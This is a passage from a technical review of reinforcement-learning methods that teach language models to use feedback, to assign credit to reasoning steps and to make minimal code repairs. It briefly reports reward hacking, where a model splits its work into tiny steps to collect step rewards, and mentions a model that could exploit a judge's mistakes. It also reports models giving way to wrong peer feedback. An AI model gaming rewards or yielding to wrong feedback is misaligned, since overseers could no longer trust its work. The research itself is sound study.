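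Some of this misplaced blame cancels out. If S1 has the same wording in all eight attempts, its four pushes up and four pushes down add up to zero. S5 follows different text in the right and wrong attempts, so its pushes cancel only if the model treats the two contexts alike. Real traces vary in wording and can run to thousands of tokens, so it may take a great many attempts to assign the blame to the right step.

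When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Penalising from the first error onwards

Liu and colleagues' method, VPPO, looks for the first error in a failed attempt. A process reward model scores each step, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the error. Tokens before the error get a value of 0.5, tokens from the error onwards get 0, and all tokens in a correct attempt get 1. VPPO then subtracts the group's average value from each token's value.

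The table applies this to the jar example, assuming that all the steps are equally long and the process reward model correctly picks S2.

| Part of the attempt | GRPO, before scaling | VPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Any step of a right attempt | +0.5 | +0.46 |
| S1 of a wrong attempt | −0.5 | −0.04 |
| S2 of a wrong attempt | −0.5 | −0.54 |
| S3 to S6 of a wrong attempt | −0.5 | −0.54 |

S1 now gets almost no blame, and a variant for stronger models raises its advantage to zero. S5 still gets as much blame as S2. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that methods usually stop at the first error because later steps inherit it, which makes their individual correctness ill-defined. S3 does inherit the error, but S5 uses only the number of boxes and the shipping price. VPPO lacks a dependency graph, which would distinguish S5 from S3.

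Failed attempts often begin with correct steps. Of 3,000 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues sampled, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and these correct openings made up 34% of the steps on average. When a model continued from such openings, at least one continuation succeeded on 8 of 30 competition problems that it had previously failed 32 times. But each problem had up to 32 openings with 32 continuations each, so the model had far more chances than before. In the InT experiment, which gave every starting point the same number of attempts, restarting from the correct steps did not help.

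The model also learned to exploit the reward for correct steps by splitting its work into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct opening, a stretch as long as the problem statement. In a trace as short as the jar example, that would probably remove the reward from S1 altogether.

VPPO had higher average accuracy than GRPO across eight sets of math problems: 35.4% versus 33.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 38.0% versus 36.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and 44.8% versus 42.9% for Qwen3-4B. An earlier method that averaged the process reward model's step scores into one number for the whole attempt did worse than GRPO on all three models, so the step scores were more useful for finding where an attempt went wrong than for grading it.

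VPPO can also learn from a problem on which every attempt fails. Liu and colleagues prove that this can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed in a simplified setting, where reasoning is a tree with H levels and few correct paths. Learning from final answers takes at least about 2^H ÷ H attempts, while learning from first errors takes at most about H, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 levels, that is roughly 52,000 attempts compared with 20. Actual gains are much smaller, in part because process reward models often identify the wrong step as the error on hard problems.

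### Searching for the step that cannot be recovered from

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, locate blame without a process reward model. Their method, ELPO, looks for the first step after which the model no longer reaches the right answer. It keeps a failed attempt up to its middle step and has the model write one to three new endings. If any of them succeeds, ELPO next searches the later half of the attempt. Otherwise, it searches the earlier half. An eight-step attempt takes three rounds. The new endings count towards a limit of 16 attempts per problem, which also applies to the competing methods.

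This step may not be the first wrong one. If the model usually corrects the bad breakage rate while writing S3, then S2 is recoverable and the search skips it. A correct step can also be irrecoverable if it commits the model to a method it can't carry out.

The search makes mistakes because it tries so few endings. A model that succeeds from a given point 30% of the time will still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. On failed competition problems, the step ELPO chose matched the result of a separate recoverability test in 66.8% of cases, compared with 32.6% for a random step.

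Training then compares endings that branch from the same point. It also relaxes the clipping limit for the chosen step and everything after it, so one update can discourage them more strongly. As with VPPO, a sound step like S5 can be discouraged too.

Liang and colleagues trained models that use tools such as a code interpreter. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 60.7% with ELPO, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method and 51.2% for GRPO. Qwen3-4B reached 72.6% with ELPO, compared with 71.9% for the best earlier method. The reported gains of 2.2% and 1.0% over the best earlier method are relative, and equal 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points. Without the search, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one competition set fell from 48.1% to 45.8%.

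### Rescoring each token with the feedback in the prompt

VPPO and ELPO don't use written feedback, so they have no use for a reviewer's reasons. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn the text of the feedback into credit for individual tokens. In their method, SDPO, the model writes an attempt y at a problem x, and the program collects feedback f, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. The program then puts f in the prompt and runs the same model over the old attempt. The model writes nothing new at this stage. It only assigns fresh probabilities to the possible tokens at each position, and training moves its ordinary predictions towards these:

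L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The program holds the second distribution fixed, so only the predictions without feedback move. The effect is to give each possible token v at position t its own advantage:

A(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ÷ π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

The table shows how this might work on the faulty jar trace after the reviewer's message about the breakage rate. The probabilities are invented.

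| Text | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "96" in S1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "a quarter" in S2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| "one eighth" as an alternative in S2 | 0.30 | 0.95 | +1.2 |
| "120" in S5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

In principle, SDPO can avoid penalizing a sound step that comes after the faulty one. How it will treat the 72 in S3 is harder to predict, because the old 24 is still in the text and the model may follow either that number or the feedback.

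In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n and was then told not to include n. Its predictions with and without this feedback differed mainly where the code set the end of the range.

On 131 programming contest problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% after SDPO and 41.2% after GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Code suits the method because an error message can include the line that failed and the input that caused it. In tests on science questions and tool use, the only feedback was a successful attempt from the same batch, and SDPO's lead was smaller, at 70.2% to 66.6%. These results are probably a better guide than the programming results to how SDPO would perform on reasoning in prose.

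Locating the blame accounts for only part of SDPO's gain over GRPO. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token in an attempt got the same advantage, as in GRPO, the method still beat GRPO. Giving each token its own advantage improved the results further.

The contents of the feedback prompt also affected accuracy. In a shorter training run, a prompt with the test output and a successful attempt led to 48.3% accuracy. Adding the failed attempt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because it biased the model towards what it had already written. SDPO also depends on the model's ability to use feedback well. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

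### Two objections to token-level credit

In May 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, argued that SDPO rewards some tokens that have little to do with the problem. They assume that the model's predictions with and without feedback fit together as parts of one joint distribution. The credits for an attempt then add up to

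log [ P(f | x, y) ÷ P(f | x) ]

which measures how much more probable the attempt makes the feedback. Stock phrases can raise this as well as sound reasoning can. In one coding attempt, the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" got about as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

A correction called CREDIT runs the model again with the same attempt and feedback but a different problem in the prompt. It multiplies each token's log probability in this run by a small weight, 0.1 in the main experiments, and subtracts the result from the token's credit. A token from a stock phrase that has a probability of 0.9 under the wrong problem gains only 0.01, while a token specific to the right problem that has a probability of 0.001 in the same run gains 0.69.

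The evidence for the repair is modest. Over five science and tool-use tasks, CREDIT raised the average from 66.0% to 67.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.8% to 68.2% for OLMo-3-7B. More than half of the OLMo-3-7B gain came from biology, and the 95% intervals for SDPO and CREDIT overlap on every task. Results got steadily worse as the weight rose above 0.1, so removing most of the generic credit hurts performance.

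The second objection, from June 2026, is that SDPO ignores how one token affects later ones. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, point out that it compares predictions at each position while treating the earlier text as given. Suppose a model that is bad at dividing by fractions can choose between a method that needs such a division and one that doesn't. With feedback in the prompt, the model might give each method's opening sentence the same probability as before, but give much lower probabilities to the later steps of the method that needs the division. SDPO would penalize those steps but not the choice of method. In the researchers' two-step example, training with this kind of credit settles at an average reward of 1/3, while a version that counts later effects reaches 2/5.

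DistIL adds a penalty to each token that grows with the average mismatch, across all later positions, between the model's predictions with and without feedback. It also replaces SDPO's divergence with cross-entropy, because moving towards a better set of predictions under SDPO's divergence can sometimes lower the reward. For example, the model with feedback may give a mediocre answer much less probability than the model without feedback does. Lowering that answer's probability can then raise the probability of a bad one.

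After five hours of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO, and Olmo3-7B averaged 71.9% and 68.8%. On the programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.2% with DistIL and 46.7% with SDPO. The two methods differ in both the divergence and the treatment of later tokens, so these comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

The extra penalty can assign blame to a bad plan, but it has a drawback for localised revision. S1 also comes before the disagreement about the breakage rate, so S1 would receive some of the blame in a failed attempt. As with GRPO, only averaging over many attempts could remove that blame.

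### Rewarding attempts written after feedback

Other researchers have the model write a new attempt after feedback, then train it on that attempt. Klissarov and colleagues did this to make a model better at using a teacher's comments. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to improve the model's first attempts for when no feedback is available.

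In their first method, Llama-3.1-8B attempts a problem, a larger model criticises the attempt, and Llama tries again with both texts in its prompt. Training then makes the second attempt more probable as a response to the original problem alone. Its advantage is

A = score of the second attempt − average score of the first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight are right after feedback. Each second attempt then gets +0.75. If the program compared the second attempts only with one another, as GRPO does, they would all get zero even though the feedback had corrected every wrong attempt.

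The second method trains the model to predict the criticism as an extra task. The table gives the accuracy of first attempts on two kinds of reasoning puzzle and on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | Binary Matrix | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.1% | 37.6% |
| GRPO on single attempts | 37.3% | 12.5% | 52.6% |
| GRPO on two attempts with feedback between them | 35.2% | 95.0% | 52.3% |
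| Second attempts as targets | 80.2% | 97.6% | 54.8% |
| Predicting the feedback | 88.0% | 97.8% | 56.7% |

Compared with GRPO on single attempts, adding feedback and a second attempt greatly improved first attempts on Binary Matrix but made little difference to them on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The new methods' gains were much larger on the puzzles than on mathematics. Training on second attempts worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with only a statement of whether the answer was correct.

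*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) requests feedback only when all eight attempts at a problem fail, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. GPT-4o summarises what went wrong and suggests a fix, and the program inserts this feedback at the start of the model's reasoning. The model then writes eight new attempts. If some succeed, GRPO compares them with the failures in the same group. If all succeed, a separate loss compares them with the previous eight failures. If all fail, the program can request feedback once more.

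Across eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4% with MulFeRL, 61.2% with GRPO, 61.5% with SDPO and 62.8% with Song and colleagues' feedback-prediction method. MulFeRL takes more compute to train because of the extra attempts. It still reached 65.6% with feedback from the untrained Qwen3-4B, so it does not depend entirely on a stronger reviewer. The feedback covers the whole group of attempts, and Li and colleagues leave feedback on individual steps to future work.

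In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model's response to feedback more directly. Their model, DITTO, imitates people in tasks such as role play and conversation, where a judge model's comments are partly a matter of taste. One part of the loss compares first attempts and attempts written after feedback in a single group. Another part compares only the attempts written after feedback, so it rewards the model for using comments well. DITTO averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO.

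### Whether the sound steps survive

All of these results measure final accuracy or task scores, not how many sound steps survived a correction. VPPO, ELPO and SDPO are designed to improve fresh attempts, so their tests don't include an old trace for the model to preserve. In MulFeRL and DITTO, the model writes its new attempt from the problem and the feedback, without the old attempt in the prompt. Only Song and colleagues' model has its old attempt in context while it writes the new one.

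The reward in Klissarov and colleagues' training does not favour local revisions. If complete rewrites succeed slightly more often than local ones, training will encourage them. Higher accuracy after feedback could therefore come with more over-editing.

Even precise credit can lead to a large change in how the model reasons. SDPO concentrates credit on relatively few tokens, yet the models it trained gave responses that were, on average, less than a third as long as those from models trained with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also tested whether training preserved other abilities. After SDPO training on code, Qwen3-8B averaged 42.4 on tests of instruction following, writing and general knowledge, compared with 43.5 before training and 41.8 after GRPO. These tests measure performance on different tasks, not changes to the steps within one trace.

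Measuring preservation would take little extra work. A tester could give the model the same faulty traces and flags before and after training and calculate the correction and preservation scores each time. A developer could also include both scores in the reward. Preservation alone would be a bad target because a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the feedback and copying the old trace.

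## Rewarding small repairs in code

Researchers in code repair already train models with rewards that penalize needless changes. This is practical for code because a researcher can take a working program, insert a bug and record the change. Undoing that change is then a known small fix, and the program's tests can check any other repair the model writes.

### Measuring a repair

As a program, the jar example takes six lines:

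```
jars = boxes * 8
broken = jars // 4
sold = jars - broken
takings = sold * 5
shipping = boxes * 10
profit = takings + shipping
```

This version has two inserted bugs. Line 2 should divide by 8, and line 6 should subtract. The tests check that the profit for 12 boxes is 300.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measure how much more a model changes than the reference fix does. Let d(X, Y) be the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn X into Y, divided by the number of tokens in the longer of the two. A token here is a name, number or symbol in the code. Then

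excess edit distance = d(model's repair, buggy program) − d(reference fix, buggy program)

Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, count lines and bugs instead:

precision = edited lines that were needed to repair a bug ÷ all edited lines

recall = bugs repaired ÷ all bugs

The table shows these measures for three repairs. The needless checks guard against negative numbers, so line 3 becomes `sold = max(jars - broken, 0)` and line 5 becomes `shipping = max(boxes, 0) * 10`.

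| Repair | Tests | Excess distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects lines 2 and 6 | pass | 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Corrects both and adds checks to lines 3 and 5 | pass | 0.23 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Corrects line 2 and adds a check to line 3 | fail | not counted | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The reference fix replaces 2 of 30 tokens, a distance of 0.07. The second repair also inserts 10 tokens, which makes 12 changes in a program of 40 tokens, a distance of 0.30. Its excess distance is the difference, 0.23. Researchers usually average excess distance over passing repairs only, because otherwise a model could get a good score by changing nothing.

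To check the repair of one bug, a program combines the model's edits near that bug with the reference fixes for all the others, then runs the tests. It also looks for the smallest part of the model's edits that still passes, so unneeded edits, such as the check on line 3, earn no credit. The method works only if the bugs are independent, meaning that fixing one doesn't change how the others must be fixed, so the benchmark keeps inserted bugs several lines apart. It also gives full credit to a fix slightly longer than the reference if every line is needed.

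Correcting line 2 of the program also corrects everything that depends on it, because the computer recalculates the later values, whereas in the written trace the model has to rewrite S3, S4 and S6 as well. A small edit and a localised revision are therefore nearly the same thing in code but can be very different in prose.

### How often models over-edit

Zhu, Lim and Kan inserted one or two bugs into each of 400 short Python functions. Half of the reference fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines. One function needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new lines validated the input, converted data types and resampled a curve, and the resulting function passed all five tests.

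The researchers asked each model to fix the function, then asked again with the added clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows four of the models, all with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Pass rate, plain request | Excess distance, plain request | Pass rate, extra clause | Excess distance, extra clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
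| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.149 | 89.0% | 0.079 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the clause cut average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Excess distance fell in every combination. On Qwen3-14B, firmer wording had a larger effect. The original clause cut excess distance from 0.123 to 0.074, a request for the smallest possible patch cut it to 0.035, and a limit of three lines cut it to 0.024. The model's pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%.

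Asking a model for minimal changes doesn't always help. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, a much older model, for minimal changes to programs in Verilog, a language for designing chips, and its pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%.

Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce over-editing. In one family of models, excess distance rose from 0.108 to 0.127 as model size increased from 14 to 32 billion parameters. Among the repairs with the largest excess, nearly two-thirds added broad checks or fallbacks, and a similar share solved the task from scratch instead of fixing the fault.

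*Precise Debugging Benchmark* has 5,751 harder programs, each with one to four single-line bugs. The researchers told all nine models to make minimal edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests at almost the same rate (75.7% and 76.1%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 71.8%, compared with 39.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex. On 484 programs with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of the time with a precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85.1% of the time with a precision of 77.8%.

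Over-editing can also make a repair fail. The researchers read a sample of failed repairs that were partly right, and in 39.2% of them the model had fixed every original bug but introduced a new one.

Letting models try up to three times raised pass rates and recall but not precision, even when the models saw the tests and error messages. Models often responded to this feedback with another broad rewrite. The result may not apply to feedback that names the faulty line.

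### Larger patches that are mostly useful

Line counts can exaggerate over-editing in larger projects. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote as agents working on whole code repositories. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real Python issues, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome.

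To find unneeded code, the researchers undid each block of a patch, one at a time, and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. By this measure, 88.7% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. Under a stricter check that also compared how the program behaved with and without each block, the agents scored 4.5 points lower than developers.

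A third of the developers' own code blocks counted as unneeded when judged by tests alone, compared with 3% under the stricter check. Tests evidently don't detect the need for a lot of code. On DeepSWE, a second benchmark whose tasks are mostly to add new features, 58% of the extra edits were code.

The comparison weakens the claim that agents over-edit more than people do. It doesn't contradict the results on short functions, where the models had a much smaller task and often rewrote working lines.

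### Training with a penalty on size

Zhu, Lim and Kan also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to make smaller repairs. They used 4,141 programs with between one and ten inserted bugs, then tested the model on familiar kinds of bug and on 20 kinds it had not seen in training. Their reinforcement learning reward was

r = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the tests pass

r = −0.2, if they fail

The first repair in the earlier table would score 0.1 and the second −0.13. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse than a failure.

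| Training | Passes, familiar bugs | Passes, unfamiliar bugs | Excess distance, unfamiliar bugs | General coding test (32.6% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preferring its smallest working repair to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

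Supervised fine-tuning on the reference fixes mostly taught the model to reverse the particular bugs it had seen. The model solved only 45.8% of cases with unfamiliar bugs, and its tiny edits were measured only on those solved cases. Of the three methods that still worked on unfamiliar bugs, reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits. It was also the only method that did not reduce general coding ability.

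The reward changed how much the model edited more than how often it succeeded. In a separate comparison with one bug per program, reinforcement learning cut excess editing from 0.089 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged, moving it from 74.5% to 75.3%. The pattern was similar on real Java bugs, few of which a model this small repairs with or without the training. Excess editing fell from 0.114 to 0.060, and the pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%.

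Ke and colleagues use a reward that needs no reference fix. It compares a model's attempts at the same program with one another:

r = 1 − β × penalty, if the tests pass

r = 0, if they fail

The penalty runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for a working repair that changes more lines than the other working repairs. It applies only when at least 80% of the attempts pass, so that the model learns to fix a program before it learns to limit its changes. In the best setting for Python, the penalty's weight, β, was only 0.05, so every working repair scored at least 0.95. This small penalty still affects training because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within each group of attempts. When every attempt in a group passes, their rewards differ only because of the penalty.

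The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A "small fix" passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference.

| Training | Python, passes | Python, small fixes | Verilog, passes | Verilog, small fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for passing tests | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| The same, with the size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

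In Verilog, a model rewarded only for passing tests learned to solve more problems but made almost no small fixes. With the penalty, almost every working repair was also small.

In one Python task, a function was supposed to round halves away from zero, but its rounding calls for positive and negative halves were swapped. The model trained on tests alone rewrote the function and got negative halves wrong, while the model trained with the penalty switched the two calls and changed nothing else.

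The 80% threshold seems to matter less than the strength of the penalty. Applying the penalty to every group gave 90.7% passes and 81.7% small fixes in Python, about the same as before. Raising β to 0.25 lowered these figures to 88.8% and 77.9%.

### Rewarding only the edits that repair a fault

A penalty on size treats all extra lines alike. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, found that the size of an edit had little to do with whether it worked. In attempts by two small models, the correlation between making a smaller edit and passing the tests was only about 0.13. Their reward therefore uses precision and recall:

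r = ⅔ × T + ⅓ × F₁

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

T is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The program calculates precision and recall by testing the model's edits to each bug separately, as in the benchmark. When all the tests pass, it sets recall to 1, on the grounds that the model must have fixed every inserted bug if the code works.

The three repairs in the earlier table would score 1.00, 0.89 and 0.17. A reward based only on tests would give them 1, 1 and 0, so training would not favor the first repair over the second. The third repair's score of 0.17 is also useful, because a model can learn from a partial repair even when none of its attempts passes. In training, the program scales the two parts of the reward separately within each group, and the weight of ⅓ is small enough that a working repair always ranks above a failed one.

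The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B on 1,205 buggy programs. The last column covers 1,512 programs that were already correct.

| Training | Passes | Precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| Tests alone | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| Ke and colleagues' size penalty | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |

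When the reward depended only on passing tests, the model's average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines during training. On the held-out programs in the table, the trained model edited slightly fewer lines than before training, but a smaller share of those lines needed editing. The lower precision and the edits to correct programs are therefore stronger evidence that this reward encourages needless edits than the number of lines edited.

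PreciseCoder matched the pass rate of training on tests alone while editing less than a quarter as many lines. Its advantage over the size penalty was smaller. With a 9-billion-parameter model, precision was almost the same (67.7% and 67.0%), and PreciseCoder's pass rate was 62.5%, compared with 59.3% for the size penalty. Testing each edit seems to help mainly by avoiding some of the failures that come with a size penalty.

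The programs used in training had only single-line bugs, but the habit of making small changes carried over to larger repairs. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9-billion-parameter model resolved 32.7% of the issues, compared with 25.9% before training and 28.1% after training on tests alone. Its successful patches changed 29% more lines than the developers' patches, compared with 58% more after training on tests alone.

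Zhan and colleagues also gave this model's reasoning traces to stronger models, which is the closest their work comes to targeted feedback. The traces often include the buggy line and reasoning about whether to change it. Adding a trace to the prompt raised precision by 4.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.4 for Qwen3.8-Max, while their pass rates hardly changed. The source of the trace mattered, since one from the untrained 9-billion-parameter model raised the precision of Qwen3.6-27B by 2.6 points but cut its pass rate by 7.4.

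### Needless changes to correct programs

The prompt for the 1,512 correct programs falsely described the code as buggy, without giving a location. Training on tests alone reduced the share of these programs that the 4-billion-parameter model left unchanged from 30.6% to 19.3%. Every program in its training data contained a bug, and the reward did not encourage it to check whether a fix was needed. PreciseCoder raised the share left unchanged to 48.0%, although its training data also contained no correct programs. The share of correct programs that the model broke fell from 19.3% before training to 13.5%.

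The model doesn't seem to have learned to recognise correct code. The 9-billion-parameter version used up its allowance of 16,384 thinking tokens on 99% of correct programs. It left 52% of those programs unchanged, but only 14% of the few on which it stopped thinking earlier. It proposed and rejected one possible bug after another, and often returned the original code when it ran out of tokens.

Training on correct programs teaches a model more directly to avoid unnecessary edits. Zhan and colleagues added correct programs to training that otherwise rewarded only passing tests, and rewarded the 4-billion-parameter model for not editing them. The model then left 73.7% of the programs in the test set unchanged. Its precision on buggy programs rose from 30.0% to 53.9%, but its pass rate fell from 55.1% to 50.6%.

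Changing the prompt worked nearly as well as training. The new prompt told the model to check for a bug first and return the code unchanged if there wasn't one. With this prompt, the untrained model left 68.3% of correct programs unchanged, compared with 71.9% for PreciseCoder. Developers who control the prompt should therefore try this before training a model.

### How far the measurements carry over

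Inserted bugs are local by design, which makes small repairs look easier and more valuable than they may be elsewhere. Zhu, Lim and Kan found that a reward based only on edit size still produced working repairs 77.5% of the time. They attribute this to how they built the dataset, where the correct program is always a few tokens away. Fixing a real fault may require a new function or a different design.

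The reference fix isn't always the only good one, or even the smallest. In a blind check of 100 working repairs with a high excess distance, an annotator judged 79 to contain needless edits, 17 to be valid alternatives and 4 to be unclear. The negative excess distance in the training table arose because some working repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference did.

An error in prose has many more valid repairs than an error in code. Suppose a memo argues that a city should adopt a road charge because a trial elsewhere cut traffic, and a reviewer points out that the trial did not cut traffic. The writer could withdraw the recommendation, make it conditional on a new trial or support it with different evidence. Each could be a proper local revision, and the shortest is not necessarily the best.

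### What a reward for reasoning steps would need

The code rewards would have to change to work on a trace, because a right answer doesn't guarantee that the steps are right. The table applies precision and recall to four revisions of the original jar trace, made after the reviewer corrected the breakage rate. Precision here is the share of changed steps that needed changing and are now correct. Recall is the share of steps that needed changing that are now correct, which is the same as the correction score from the earlier test.

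| Revision | Final answer | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only S2 | wrong | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.40 |
| Changes S2 and S6, leaving 72 jars and takings of 360 | right | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.67 |
| Changes S2, S3, S4 and S6 correctly | right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Also changes S5 to 150, making the profit 270 | wrong | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.67 |

The second revision reaches 300 with only two changes, but its middle steps still describe the old calculation. If a correct final answer counted as passing the tests, both size-based rewards would score this revision higher than the correct one because it changes less. PreciseCoder's reward would score the two equally because it sets recall to 1 whenever the tests pass. A reward for traces has to drop that rule and measure recall on the steps. It should also count only changes outside the must-change list as excess.

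Each training example would need a list of steps that must change and a list of steps that must stay the same, which a developer can produce the same way as for the test items described earlier. A program could then check each step as PreciseCoder checks each edit, by putting the model's version of the step into an otherwise correct trace and testing whether it fits. If the steps are written in ordinary prose, a judge model would have to decide whether two steps mean the same thing, and the model in training might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

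When no single reference revision exists, a checker could adapt Goel and colleagues' method by restoring the old version of each changed step in turn and testing whether the trace is still consistent. Restoring 72 jars in S3 after the correction to S2 would create a contradiction, so the change to S3 was needed. This test would miss needless changes that support one another. In the last row of the table, restoring only S5 to 120 would contradict the profit of 270 in S6, so the checker would wrongly classify the change to S5 as needed. To catch such changes, it would have to restore related steps together, and a dependency graph could identify those steps.

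Training should also include correct traces paired with mistaken feedback, and reward the model for leaving them unchanged. In code, adding correct programs reduced the pass rate on buggy ones, so a developer would have to tune the proportion of correct traces. The developer would also have to check separately that the model's answers still depend on its written steps, as with any reward based on the text of a trace.

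## Accepting right feedback and resisting wrong feedback

Suppose a reviewer sends two comments on the original jar trace. One correctly gives the breakage rate as one eighth, and the other wrongly claims that the shipping cost in S5 should be 150. To reach the correct profit of 300, a model must accept the first comment and reject the second. If it accepts both, it repairs S2 but introduces an error in S5 and reports a profit of 270. If it rejects both, it keeps S5 correct but leaves the profit at 240.

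Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that one model accepted nearly all peer feedback and another resisted most of it, whether the feedback was right or wrong. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers. When all six were right, it corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4% of its correct answers but corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B would look excellent on a test that gave only right feedback, even though wrong feedback usually misled it.

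### When models resist good feedback

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much models gain from nearly ideal feedback. A model attempts a question. If its answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which is given the right answer and sometimes a full solution, explains the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tries again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt. In one example, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more. The model correctly works out that 35 are left after the first loss, but then subtracts the 2 from 58 and answers 56. The feedback points out that the 2 should come off the 35.

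The researchers compared each model's final accuracy with the accuracy it could have reached by using all the feedback, after allowing for poor feedback. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, even the best models fell 15–25 percentage points short, or roughly five to seven problems. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they fell 3–8 points short. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

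Detailed feedback still helped. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations, about 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The model o4-mini then classified why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking on, never solved some questions. Depending on the task, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback.

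Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for models' resistance to feedback. Resistance had little to do with how many reasoning steps a problem needed or how familiar its subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of very hard questions was not the cause. Presenting the same history as a conversation made little difference. Sampling more randomly barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

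Evidence is mixed on whether a model's confidence predicts its resistance to feedback. The average probability of the tokens in a model's first answer did not predict how much it would improve at multiplication. But models improved least on questions with low semantic entropy, meaning that their answers varied little in meaning when they answered the same question repeatedly. In more than 95% of cases, models said they understood the feedback and were willing to update, yet they often failed to make the correction.

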